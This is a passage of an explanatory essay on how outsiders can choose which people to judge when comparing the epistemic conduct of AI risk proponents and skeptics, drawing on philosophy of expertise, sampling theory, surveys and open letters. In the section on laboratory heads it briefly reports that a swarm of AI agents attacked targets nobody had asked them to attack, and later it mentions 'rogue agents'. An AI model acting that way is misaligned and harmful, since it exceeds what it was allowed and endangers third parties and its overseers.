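# Choosing whom to judge when comparing the epistemic conduct of AI risk proponents and skeptics

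## Judging a side of the AI risk debate by the people who speak for it

The AI risk debate is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or do comparable, permanent harm. Proponents consider the risk serious, while skeptics consider it negligible, badly argued for, or a distraction from more important matters. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, says that companies are trying to build systems far smarter than all humans and that nobody knows how to do so safely. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown and worries more about centralized control of AI. The debate intensified in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic and several chief executives called for a slowdown,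 according to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). By November, Meta's chief AI officer was warning that people could lose control of self-improving systems, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Researchers also disagree about AI risk, so a member of the public who decides to trust an expert must still choose which one. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish summary of the results, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80 percent, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a figure. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts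 Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

Many outsiders to the AI risk debate ask which side argues more honestly and carefully. They are asking about epistemic conduct, which is how people handle evidence and disagreement, including whether they answer objections, admit errors, and say how sure they are. This question looks easier than the technical one because outsiders can see much of this conduct themselves. They usually answer it by thinking of a few well-known people on each side.

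### Choosing between experts without being one

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) gives the account of this problem that later philosophers start from. A novice has no opinions about the disputed subject, or too little confidence in them to judge anyone else's by them. Two apparent experts contradict each other, and the novice wants a good reason to trust one more than the other without first becoming an expert.

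Goldman explains why a novice mostly cannot judge between two experts by weighing their arguments. He divides what experts say into esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check, and exoteric ones, whose truth he can. Scher's claim that nobody knows how to build superhuman AI safely is esoteric even though it is in plain English, because a reader can understand it but has no means of checking it. Even a novice who granted an expert's premises could not tell how strongly they support her conclusion, and her rival will deny that they do. The novice can instead look at how the two experts argue, infer which of them has the greater expertise, and conclude that this expert is more likely to be right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, agrees that a novice who tries to settle the issue himself has very poor prospects, but questions whether assessing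 the experts will reliably get him to a better justified judgment either, at least in some cases.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence and does not claim the list is complete. Each suggests a marker, a sign of good or bad conduct that a non-expert can check. Some of the markers here adapt his discussion to conduct and are not his own tests.

- (A) The arguments that the experts offer for their own view and against their rival's. The marker is whether a person answers her opponent's rebuttals. Goldman imagines an expert who meets every piece of her opponent's evidence with a rebuttal, while the opponent never manages one in return. He puts much less weight on speed and polish, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also have.
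- (B) Agreement from other experts. The marker is whether a supporter can name objections that she considered for herself, and say why she rejected them, instead of pointing to the leading figure on her side.
- (C) Appraisals of the expert by other experts, including degrees and other credentials. Credentials certify competence more than conduct. A marker closer to conduct is whether colleagues who reject her conclusion still vouch for her summaries of their work.
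- (D) Interests and biases. The marker is whether she says openly who pays her.
- (E) Her track record. The marker is whether she makes dated forecasts that anyone can check later, and owns up to the misses.

Source (B) is weaker than it looks, and Goldman shows why with a little probability theory. Suppose that an expert X believes some hypothesis H. Her belief supports H to the degree that she would be likelier to hold it if H were true than if H were false:

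P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If X would believe H 80 percent of the time when it is true and 40 percent of the time when it is false, the ratio is 2. Now a second expert, Y, agrees with her. Y's agreement multiplies the ratio by a second one:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false)

Suppose X endorses a claim, H, and that she is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. A disciple who agrees with X 90 percent of the time whether or not H is true contributes a ratio of 90/90, or 1, and so adds no evidence. A colleague who checks the claim, and who would agree with X 90 percent of the time if H is true but only 45 percent of the time if it is false, doubles the ratio to 4. A long list of names on one side of the AI risk debate may therefore carry little more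 weight than a single name, depending on how those people formed their opinions.

On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with nonprofit sponsors, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. He adds that the novice learns less when both rivals have something to gain, as they often do. The AI dispute looks like such a case. Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide to the dispute despite its headline, reports that those who want faster development accuse the other side of fronting for companies that hope to crush their rivals through regulation. It also notes that the accusers make their own fortunes from the technology.

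Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. For example, only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell whether she was right. This method works poorly for the central claim of the AI dispute. A catastrophe that proved the proponents right would come too late to help anyone choose an adviser, and a year without a catastrophe doesn't refute anyone who expected one later. People can still build a track record through smaller forecasts about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date.

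Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, asks what a citizen with a high-school education and a web browser can find out about the people who make scientific claims. She starts with expertise, which she ranks on eight levels, from laypeople up to the leaders of a field. Anyone can look up whether a person regularly publishes in the field's peer-reviewed journals. However, a person's expertise doesn't always match the quality of their conduct. Field found that the least concerned of his 111 experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, which is evidence about what those experts know but not about how they treat objections.

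Anderson's next two criteria, honesty and epistemic responsibility, concern conduct directly. Signs of dishonesty include cherry-picking data, quoting out of context, and persistently misrepresenting opponents. Epistemic responsibility means being accountable to other inquirers. One way to fail at it is what she calls dialogic irrationality, which means repeating a publicly refuted claim without responding to the refutation. In her example, a denier of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist describes the line of fossils from a four-legged hoofed animal to modern toothed whales, and the denier just repeats his claim. If he had replied that two of the animals in the line were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but a listener who knows nothing about fossils could still tell that he was responding to the refutation.

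Anderson's last criterion is whether the trustworthy experts agree, which a novice can judge from surveys with representative samples. When judging a single speaker, the corresponding test is whether she cites such a survey when she says "most experts think". Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment where there is no consensus, and judging by the Nordic survey and Field's, there is none on AI catastrophe. But a legislator has to vote for or against a bill, and may be tempted to let the speakers' conduct decide her vote.

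### From a few people to a whole camp

Goldman's and Anderson's criteria apply primarily to individual speakers, but the public argument is largely about camps. A camp is everyone who counts as a proponent, or everyone who counts as a skeptic, under some rule of membership. (What the rule should be is a separate question; TPR counts several factions and denies that there are just two sides.) People on both sides pass camp verdicts, which are judgments about how one camp as a whole conducts itself compared with the other. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a paper from the proponents' side, describes skeptics as smart and ethical, but also calls many of them "deniers" and maintains that people who doubt the theory of evolution are more likely to doubt AI risk. In the other direction, a cybersecurity researcher in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* says that the doomsday arguments appeal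 to "a certain childish style of thinking".

The reasoning that leads to a camp verdict usually has four steps, and a different kind of error can enter at each.

1. These people are exemplars of the camp, that is, people whose conduct can serve as evidence about it. The error here is one of choice. A person may not belong to the camp at all, or may belong to it and have come to mind because of the very conduct in question, for instance a talent for provocation.
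2. They behave thus. This is where errors of measurement come in. The observer may misread a marker, apply it more strictly to one camp than to the other, or judge a whole career by one bad afternoon on social media.
3. So the camp behaves thus. Even if every exemplar belongs to the camp and every observation is correct, the rest of the camp may behave differently. The error is one of generalization.
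4. So the camp's claims deserve more trust, or less. The error here is one of relevance, since careful people can be wrong and careless people right, and the step needs an argument of its own.

Most readers get their choice of representatives from the press. A guide by the news agency AFP, which ran in Africanews and as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), says that the worried people inside the industry are "best represented" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and that venture capital figures such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks best represent the enthusiasts. It gives no criterion for "best". The one-line description of Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) sets Amodei against Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia.

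Goldman allows one way of reasoning from a few experts to many. If a novice has verified from track records that certain people have real expertise, then the people they train or vouch for plausibly have comparable expertise. This inference depends on training or vetting, whereas people join a camp in the AI dispute by holding an opinion. Some members do share teachers or employers, and Goldman's inference may partly apply to them. But one proponent's habit of admitting errors is little reason to expect the same habit in another proponent she has never met, and this is also true among skeptics.

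### Two honest observers and two verdicts

An invented example shows how much can go wrong between the first step and the third. Suppose that each camp has ten members, and that each member gets one point for answering the best-known objection to their view, one for having publicly corrected an error, and one for putting probabilities on their forecasts. In each camp, three members score 3, two score 2, three score 1 and two score 0, so both camps average 1.6.

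Ruth has found three careful proponents in the long essays she reads, and she knows skeptics mainly from television debates. Anders knows proponents mainly from short video clips, but he has found three careful skeptics in the academic journals he reads.

| Observer | Scores of three proponents | Scores of three skeptics | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3, 3, 2 (average 2.7) | 1, 1, 0 (average 0.7) | Proponents argue better |
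| Anders | 1, 1, 0 (average 0.7) | 3, 3, 2 (average 2.7) | Skeptics argue better |

Neither of them cheats. If they exchanged lists, each would give the other's six people the same marks, and everyone they name does belong to the camp in question. Yet their verdicts contradict each other, and both are false, since the camps do not differ. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because someone who drew three names at random from each camp would find the proponents totaling 8 or more and the skeptics 2 or less, as Ruth did, only about once in 190 tries. Ruth's verdict is wrong because of how the names reached her.

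In statistics, the population is everyone the conclusion is about, here the ten members of each camp. The sample is the people someone looks at, here three from each camp. The sampling frame is the list or rule from which the sample comes, which for Ruth amounts to "proponents who write long essays" and "skeptics who appear on television". A selection effect is a difference between the sample and the population caused by how the sample was chosen.

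Selection effects are easy to see in opinions about the risk itself. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarizes a Business Insider report on six AI safety experts. Five of them gave probabilities of an AI-driven catastrophe or extinction, over various periods: 15 percent, more than 50 percent (twice), roughly 70 percent and 99.9 percent. Scher told TVW that the median answer among AI researchers in an AI Impacts survey was something like 10 percent. If he has the number right, even the lowest of the five figures is above that median, although the different periods make the comparison loose. Business Insider had warned that the six, who all work on AI safety, do not necessarily represent AI researchers in general, so a reader who generalized from them would be responsible for the mistake.

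A random draw from a known list avoids that problem, and Anderson reports a small example from the climate dispute. The Oregon Petition, a list of people who reject the scientific consensus on global warming, claimed 31,072 signers as of 2008, of whom about 1,400 claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. Scientific American took a random sample of 30 signers who claimed such doctorates and found one active researcher and six people who said they would not sign again. Six out of 30 is 20 percent, but with such a small sample the true share among those signers could easily be anywhere from about 10 to 37 percent. This chance error shrinks as the sample grows. But even a larger sample would not show what climate scientists at large think, because the list contains only people who signed. Similarly, if the magazine had called the signers who gave the most interviews, calling 300 instead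 of 30 would only have given it a more exact answer about signers who give interviews.

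## Who belongs to each side

Scientific American could draw names from the Oregon Petition. No such list exists for AI risk proponents or skeptics, so anyone comparing the two camps first has to decide who belongs to each. One observer may count as proponents only the people who have called for a halt to AI development, while another counts everyone who works for an AI safety organization. These observers could agree about each person's conduct and still disagree about the conduct of proponents as a group.

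### Three rules of membership

People who talk about the camps mostly use one of three rules to decide who belongs to each, usually without saying which. A belief rule sorts people by what they say about the risk, a signature rule by whether they signed a particular public statement, and an affiliation rule by their employer, funder or social circle.

The belief rule is closest to what the dispute is about, but it requires a threshold for how much belief is enough. People at the extremes are easy to classify. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and perhaps the best-known proponent, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams. A threshold of 50 percent would therefore exclude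 him from the proponents, while one of 1 percent would include many people who have never thought of themselves as proponents.

It may be better to ask people whether they think the risk deserves a large effort now than to ask them for a percentage. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a planner who acts on behalf of humanity, and find that the planner would spend heavily to reduce the risk of extinction even if that risk were low. So a person can think catastrophe unlikely and still take it seriously. Growiec and Prettner also describe a group, often economists, who consider both the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive growth hugely exaggerated. Accounts of two opposing sides tend to miss this group. Under a rule that sorts people by belief, they are skeptics, though most of them will never appear in a television debate about AI risk. The rule leaves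 out people who have not said what they think, and the Nordic experts who answered that nobody knows enough to give a figure.

A signature is easier to check than a belief, and it has a date, but it shows only that a person accepted a certain text. According to the online guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, LeCun agreed to the Asilomar Principles of 2017, a set of guidelines for AI research. Classifying people by whether they signed the principles would therefore make LeCun a proponent. However, the principle on catastrophic and existential risks requires only planning "commensurate with their expected impact", which a person who expects no impact can accept.

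Affiliation is the loosest of the three. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the evening the statement appeared, when 546 of Anthropic's roughly 5,567 employees had signed. If we count everyone at Anthropic as a proponent, we include all 5,567, but if we count only those who signed, we include about one in ten. (Many of the others may agree with the statement but not have signed by then.) Working at Meta doesn't show which camp someone belongs to, because the company has employed LeCun as well as a chief scientist who signed "Pacing the Frontier" and the executive who gave the November warning about losing control.

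Affiliation is still worth recording, because people who share an employer or an internet forum may have taken their opinions from one another, and agreement of that kind carries little weight in Goldman's arithmetic.

### Four kinds of skeptic

AI ethics scholars mostly object that talk of extinction distracts from harm that companies are already doing. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made this objection on March 31, 2023, in response to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They wrote the response with their two co-authors on a well-known 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots". They dismissed the letter's picture of powerful digital minds as hype, and pointed instead to exploited workers, data taken without consent, and power concentrated in a few hands. They also asked for regulation, above all rules requiring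 companies to disclose how they build their systems.

Critics of current methods think the technology is too limited to be dangerous in the way proponents fear. On October 1, 2026, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Eleven days later he told journalists in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he argued that outside mathematics and software, today's AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, and that progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts language models but draws different conclusions from LeCun's, and his case is discussed separately below.

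Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023) that AI has no wants and will not decide to kill anyone. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October, he wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives. AFP's 2026 guide still placed him among the leading enthusiasts.

Some skeptics also work inside the laboratories, but few are easy to name. LeCun was the most visible until he left Meta. He now runs his own laboratory, AMI Labs, so he belongs to two of these groups. Most laboratory employees had not signed "Pacing the Frontier" when the first counts came out, but that doesn't show how many of them are skeptics.

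These groups agree on little except that the proponents are wrong. Bender and Gebru think companies exaggerate what AI can do and want more regulation, while Andreessen thinks AI will transform nearly everything and wants much less regulation. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun fears that large companies will shape the rules to shut out newcomers. That puts him nearer to Andreessen on regulation, though he is nearer to Bender on what language models can do. An observer who watched Andreessen handle an objection would learn almost nothing about how Bender handles one.

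Yampolskiy classifies skeptics differently in his 2021 paper, *AI Risk Skepticism*. He separates skeptics, who doubt the danger of future superintelligent systems, from deniers, who reject any concern even about systems already in use. He concedes that the evidence about future systems is weaker than the evidence about current ones. He also introduces the "AI safety skeptic", who accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can make AI safe. Any sensible rule that sorts people by belief would count that person as a proponent.

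He then sorts skeptics by what leads them to their view:

- they are not experts at all;
- they are experts in building AI but not in its safety;
- they belong to skeptic organizations and question everything by habit;
- they have not read the literature;
- they know only weak versions of the argument;
- they have money, careers or pride at stake.

The list has no entry for a skeptic who knows the field, has read the best arguments, has nothing to gain, and still disagrees. Anyone who used it to decide whom to sample would prejudge the comparison, since nearly every entry describes a failing. Yampolskiy's 2023 follow-up with Vemir Ambartsoumean, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, explicitly treats skepticism as error, sorting it "by the type of mistaken thinking involved".

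Yampolskiy's list of objections is more useful because it classifies claims rather than faults. It includes objections about priorities, such as "something else is more important", which is roughly the ethics scholars' position, and technical objections, such as the claim that drives for self-preservation and control appear only if someone programs them in. It also includes ethical objections, such as "let the smarter beings win" and "let's gamble". People who raise these may well believe that AI could end humanity and accept it. A rule that sorted people by this belief would put them beside Hinton, which few people on either side would want.

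### Three kinds of proponent

Forum theorists worked out much of the case for expecting AI catastrophe on websites such as LessWrong, outside universities. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in March 2023 that governments should shut down large-scale AI training, and he and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

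The academics have conventional scientific careers. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the most eminent proponents, shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, the most eminent skeptic, for related work. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio co-wrote a Science article on managing extreme AI risks with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and more than twenty others. Russell thinks many of his opponents' objections amount to wishful thinking, but he has granted, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that some are substantial. Hinton's warnings have become more urgent, and in late 2026 he was saying that the US Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

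Laboratory heads warn of the risk while building the systems. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes his main reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators within the companies, letting leading companies agree to limit the rate of progress, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly supported him.

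The groups overlap here as well. Dawn Song, who co-wrote the Science article, is a Berkeley professor and by 2026 was also a vice president at Meta.

Proponents disagree sharply with one another, mainly about whether anyone should be building these systems at all. Soares commented on "Pacing the Frontier" clause by clause, and thezvi's post reproduces his comments. He objected to the opening words about realizing AI's potential because he thinks AI also has the potential to wipe people out. He wanted the signers to ask for the option to stop, and called the statement "a far cry from real candor", though he was glad it existed. By November some critics were accusing Anthropic of planning to eventually hand power over to AI systems, a charge they called "Handoverism". Amodei replied at length, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

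Estimates of the danger also differ widely, even among people who do similar work. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, puts the risk at 70 percent unless governments regulate or the companies slow down together. A skeptic who shows that Williams is overconfident has not thereby shown that Hubinger is.

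### Open letters as lists of members

Open letters are the nearest thing to membership rolls, and they have the advantage that people put their own names on them. Four of them bear on the AI risk dispute:

- The pause letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.
- The Statement on AI Risk of May 2023 was a single sentence that made reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
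- The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.
- "Pacing the Frontier", of July 2026, asked for tools to slow AI down but not for a slowdown.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) |
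|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | signed | signed | signed | not eligible |
| Russell | signed | signed | signed | not eligible |
| Hinton | no | signed | signed | not eligible |
| Amodei | no | signed | no | signed |
| Altman | no | signed | no | OpenAI endorsed it |

These lists do not reliably show who is a proponent. Amodei signed in May 2023, did not sign in October 2025, and signed again in July 2026. His view of the danger probably stayed much the same throughout, and he will endorse a warning or a request for tools but not a ban on what his company is trying to build. Hinton did not sign the pause letter because he was still working for Google, and he later said that he had not wanted to criticize AI companies in public before he quit. Yudkowsky did not sign it either, because he thought it asked for too little.

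"Pacing the Frontier" was open only to employees of AI companies, which excluded most academics and forum theorists, however worried they were. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on July 28 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic. Another 267 were anonymous, so nobody can check how they behave. Jacob Coxon was one of the named signers. If the list were limited to current employees, he would have dropped off it when he resigned that September, just as his warnings made him one of the most prominent proponents in the world.

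Signers of the same text also disagree about much else. Micah Carroll of OpenAI commented that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the present pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good, but he signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that they do not want a pause (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers all agreed to one modest request, so an observer cannot infer a shared worldview from the list.

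A list of signers on another subject can divide the same companies differently. Willison (2026) describes a letter about open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign the letter and published its own position three days later.

Some of the change between 2023 and 2026 seems real. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that co-founders and chief scientists were increasingly leading a campaign that had once belonged to "AI skeptics", academics and local opponents of data centers. Axios uses "AI skeptics" to mean people who distrust AI, who may well be AI risk proponents, so a news search for skeptics will turn up some people from the wrong side. LeCun has not changed his position. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the same month as his remarks in Seoul,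 he blamed the summer's rogue agents on leaky test environments and called Amodei "deluded".

For others, the latest statement above is at least a year old. Bender and Gebru's reply to the pause letter shows where they stood in 2023, before the agents' attacks and the laboratories' calls for a slowdown. Placing them on a side now requires a more recent statement.

### Hard cases

Marcus signed the pause letter, and in May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that AI needs safety reviews like those for new drugs. If the letter's signatories count as proponents, he is one. But in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, written in early 2026, he attacks people who have insisted that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people in every area) is almost here. He argues that they meant to slow AI down but instead gave its makers free publicity and helped convince the White House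 that language models were vital to the nation.

Marcus is hard to place because he also fears a disaster. He thinks governments may use unreliable AI in war and so cause "thousands or millions of unnecessary deaths". Whether this makes him a proponent depends on whether the catastrophe has to come from AI that is too capable. The usual argument is about advanced AI escaping human control, and on that question he is closer to the skeptics, because he rejects the forecasts that the urgent version of the argument relies on. An observer could reasonably call him a proponent instead, but she can't switch his side depending on how well he argues.

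Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to spread over decades because institutions change slowly. They accept that AI can cause serious harm, but consider uncontrollable superintelligence too speculative to justify drastic policies, and prefer measures that help society withstand many kinds of shock. They are skeptics under the belief rule, but fit none of the four kinds above, since they neither want acceleration nor treat AI as mostly hype. They are closer to the economists whom Growiec and Prettner place in the middle. Leaving this group out excludes some of the skeptics who engage most closely with the proponents' arguments, which makes skeptics as a whole look worse than they are.

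Some executives warn of the risk while building the systems, which makes them proponents by their own statements, though arguably accelerationists in practice. Axios calls Altman "a leading proponent of AI acceleration" in the same article where he says that companies may have to pace AI development. The Irish Times lists reasons to suspect such warnings: the companies may want relief from a costly race, a cartel protected by friendly regulators, or a way to forestall outside rules. If these suspicions are right, a rule that sorts people by belief misclassifies these executives, because it can only use the beliefs they state.

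An observer can count Altman as a proponent based on his public statements without settling whether he is sincere. She can also sample the laboratory heads as a separate subgroup and report on them separately. If their deeds don't match their words, that is evidence about them, but not against Soares, who runs no AI company and has criticized the existing ones, or against a professor who signed the same one-sentence statement as Altman in 2023.

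### Clusters of belief

Field looked for groups in his survey's answers instead of assigning people to sides beforehand, but he still had to choose whom to survey. He invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship for which he ran the survey.

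Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field then looked at which answers went together. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to agree that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

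These are clusters of statements, and the respondents themselves don't necessarily fall into two groups. Field linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent (0.25 squared) of the variation in the other. Many respondents also agreed with statements from both clusters. Of the respondents, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both.

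The sample is also a reason for caution, because nine in ten of the people Field invited did not answer, and he acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. On average, the safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than the other respondents that the risks are overstated (1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry). But all nine averages he gives for safety researchers are whole numbers divided by seven (1.57 is 11/7), so they probably come from seven people, most of whom he had found through a single fellowship.

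Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the literature. His main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. His abstract says that only 21 percent of respondents had heard of it, but in his detailed results, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. That leaves 16 percent who knew a little, so at least 37 percent had heard of it.

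Familiarity with the idea correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the subject far-fetched have little reason to learn its vocabulary. And ignorance of the literature cannot explain the skepticism of people such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who have written at length about the arguments they reject.

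## Five ways a person can represent a side

AFP's guide to the AI dispute named Amodei as the person who best represents the worried people inside the industry, but "represents" could mean several things. Most of those people may think as he does, or governments and investors may listen to him more than to the others. He has the right to speak for a company, and he may argue the case better than anyone else. An opponent might also nominate him because a man who builds what he warns about is easy to attack.

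There are at least five senses in which a person can represent a camp, and each suits a different question.

- A typical member resembles most of the others in the respects that matter. Typical members show what the people in a camp are mostly like.
- An influential member changes what other people believe or do. Influential members matter to someone who asks whose conduct has the largest consequences.
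- An authorized spokesperson can commit a group by speaking. Her statements show what the group's position is and who has to answer for it.
- The weakest advocate makes the worst case for the view that anyone really makes. He shows how bad the arguments get, and whether the other members do anything about it.
- The strongest advocate makes the best case for the view. She is the person to read for someone who wants to know whether the view is right.

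### Typical members

Political scientists who study a few countries in depth also have to decide which ones can represent the rest. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, describe seven kinds of case to choose: typical, diverse, extreme, deviant, influential, most similar and most different. They illustrate most of these with 1995 data on wealth and democracy. They fit a curve that predicts each country's democracy score from its income per head, then calculate the residual, the gap between the predicted and actual scores. A typical country has a residual close to zero. Twenty-six countries came within a point of the prediction, and a researcher could reasonably study any of them. A very rich and very democratic country can be typical in this sense because it fits the pattern, even though it is far from average in both wealth and democracy.

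Seawright and Gerring are mainly interested in causes and say that descriptive studies may need other procedures, so their definitions apply to the AI camps only by analogy. But they also say that nobody can pick a typical case without already knowing a good deal about the whole population, and that requirement applies in full. This is a problem for a novice, because if she knew how carefully most proponents argue, she would not need an exemplar. She can instead choose people who are typical in ways she can look up, such as their occupation and employer, and then find out how they argue. Even this can mislead her, because, as Seawright and Gerring point out, a case may fit a model's predictions exactly and still be unusual in some way that the model leaves out.

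Almost half the signers on the saved copy of "Pacing the Frontier" worked at Anthropic, so a typical proponent on that list is an Anthropic employee. A typical skeptic might be a machine-learning researcher who said in Field's survey that catastrophic risks are overstated and has never published anything about them. Most readers would not recognize either person's name, and anyone whose name they do recognize is unlike most of the camp.

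One typical person also provides very little evidence. Seawright and Gerring had a computer draw 500 random samples of five cases each from a population whose values ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5. The sample averages had a standard deviation of 0.128, so about a third of them missed the true average by more than that. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the standard deviation fell to about 0.009. They conclude that a researcher who can study only a few cases should choose them deliberately, and they think that a diverse set, which covers the full range, probably has the best claim to be representative. For AI risk skeptics, this would mean choosing at least one ethics scholar, one critic of current methods, one accelerationist and one laboratory insider, although choosing one of each gives the smallest group as much weight as the largest. The simulations in *A Careful Look at Modern Case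 Selection Methods* support diverse selection, but simple random sampling was also among the three methods that generally did best at estimating causal effects.

### Influential members

Seawright and Gerring call a case influential if the overall result would change a lot without it, or with a different score for it. Cook's distance, a standard measure of influence, shows how far the estimates move when a researcher drops one case. In the data on wealth and democracy, dropping Nepal moved them by far the most. Seawright and Gerring add that an influential case is typically not representative, because a case that resembled the rest of the sample would not have an unusual effect on the result.

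This differs from social influence, which is power over what other people believe or do. A famous skeptic who behaves like every other skeptic has no unusual effect on the camp's average. But an observer with only a few exemplars should still use the statistical check. Suppose she gives four skeptics 2 points each for their conduct and a fifth skeptic 0, so that the five average 1.6, while her proponents average 1.8. If she leaves out the fifth skeptic, the other four average 2 and score higher than the proponents, so her original verdict depended entirely on one person.

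The best reason to study socially influential people is that their errors do more harm. If a legislator hears about AI risk from two witnesses, the conduct of thousands of other researchers makes little difference to her vote. A critic also needs a specific person or text to respond to. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) to answer people who had told them that their work would destroy the world. They found no standard argument and no text that unified the AI safety community, so they responded to the book that its "central figure", Yudkowsky, wrote with Soares. This was a sensible choice, because it gave them a definite text that a great many worried people had read or at least heard of.

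Who is influential depends on the audience. Yudkowsky has shaped the forum theorists more than anyone else, Hinton probably reaches more of the general public, and Amodei has more influence in business and government. Among skeptics, journalists often turn to LeCun, while Andreessen has influence with investors. So an observer who says she is studying a camp's most influential member should also say whom that person influences. Seawright and Gerring note that researchers often choose cases for their prominence. They accept this as a legitimate practical reason but warn that it can produce highly misleading results, since prominence alone is no reason to think a case resembles the others.

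### Authorized spokespersons

A press secretary represents a government whether or not she resembles anyone in it. Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, explains how a group can say something through such a person. She distinguishes this from coordinated assertion, in which all the members act together to convey a message, like stranded tourists who work together to spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. The more common kind is what she calls authority-based assertion. A group asserts a proposition in this way if its spokesperson meets three conditions:

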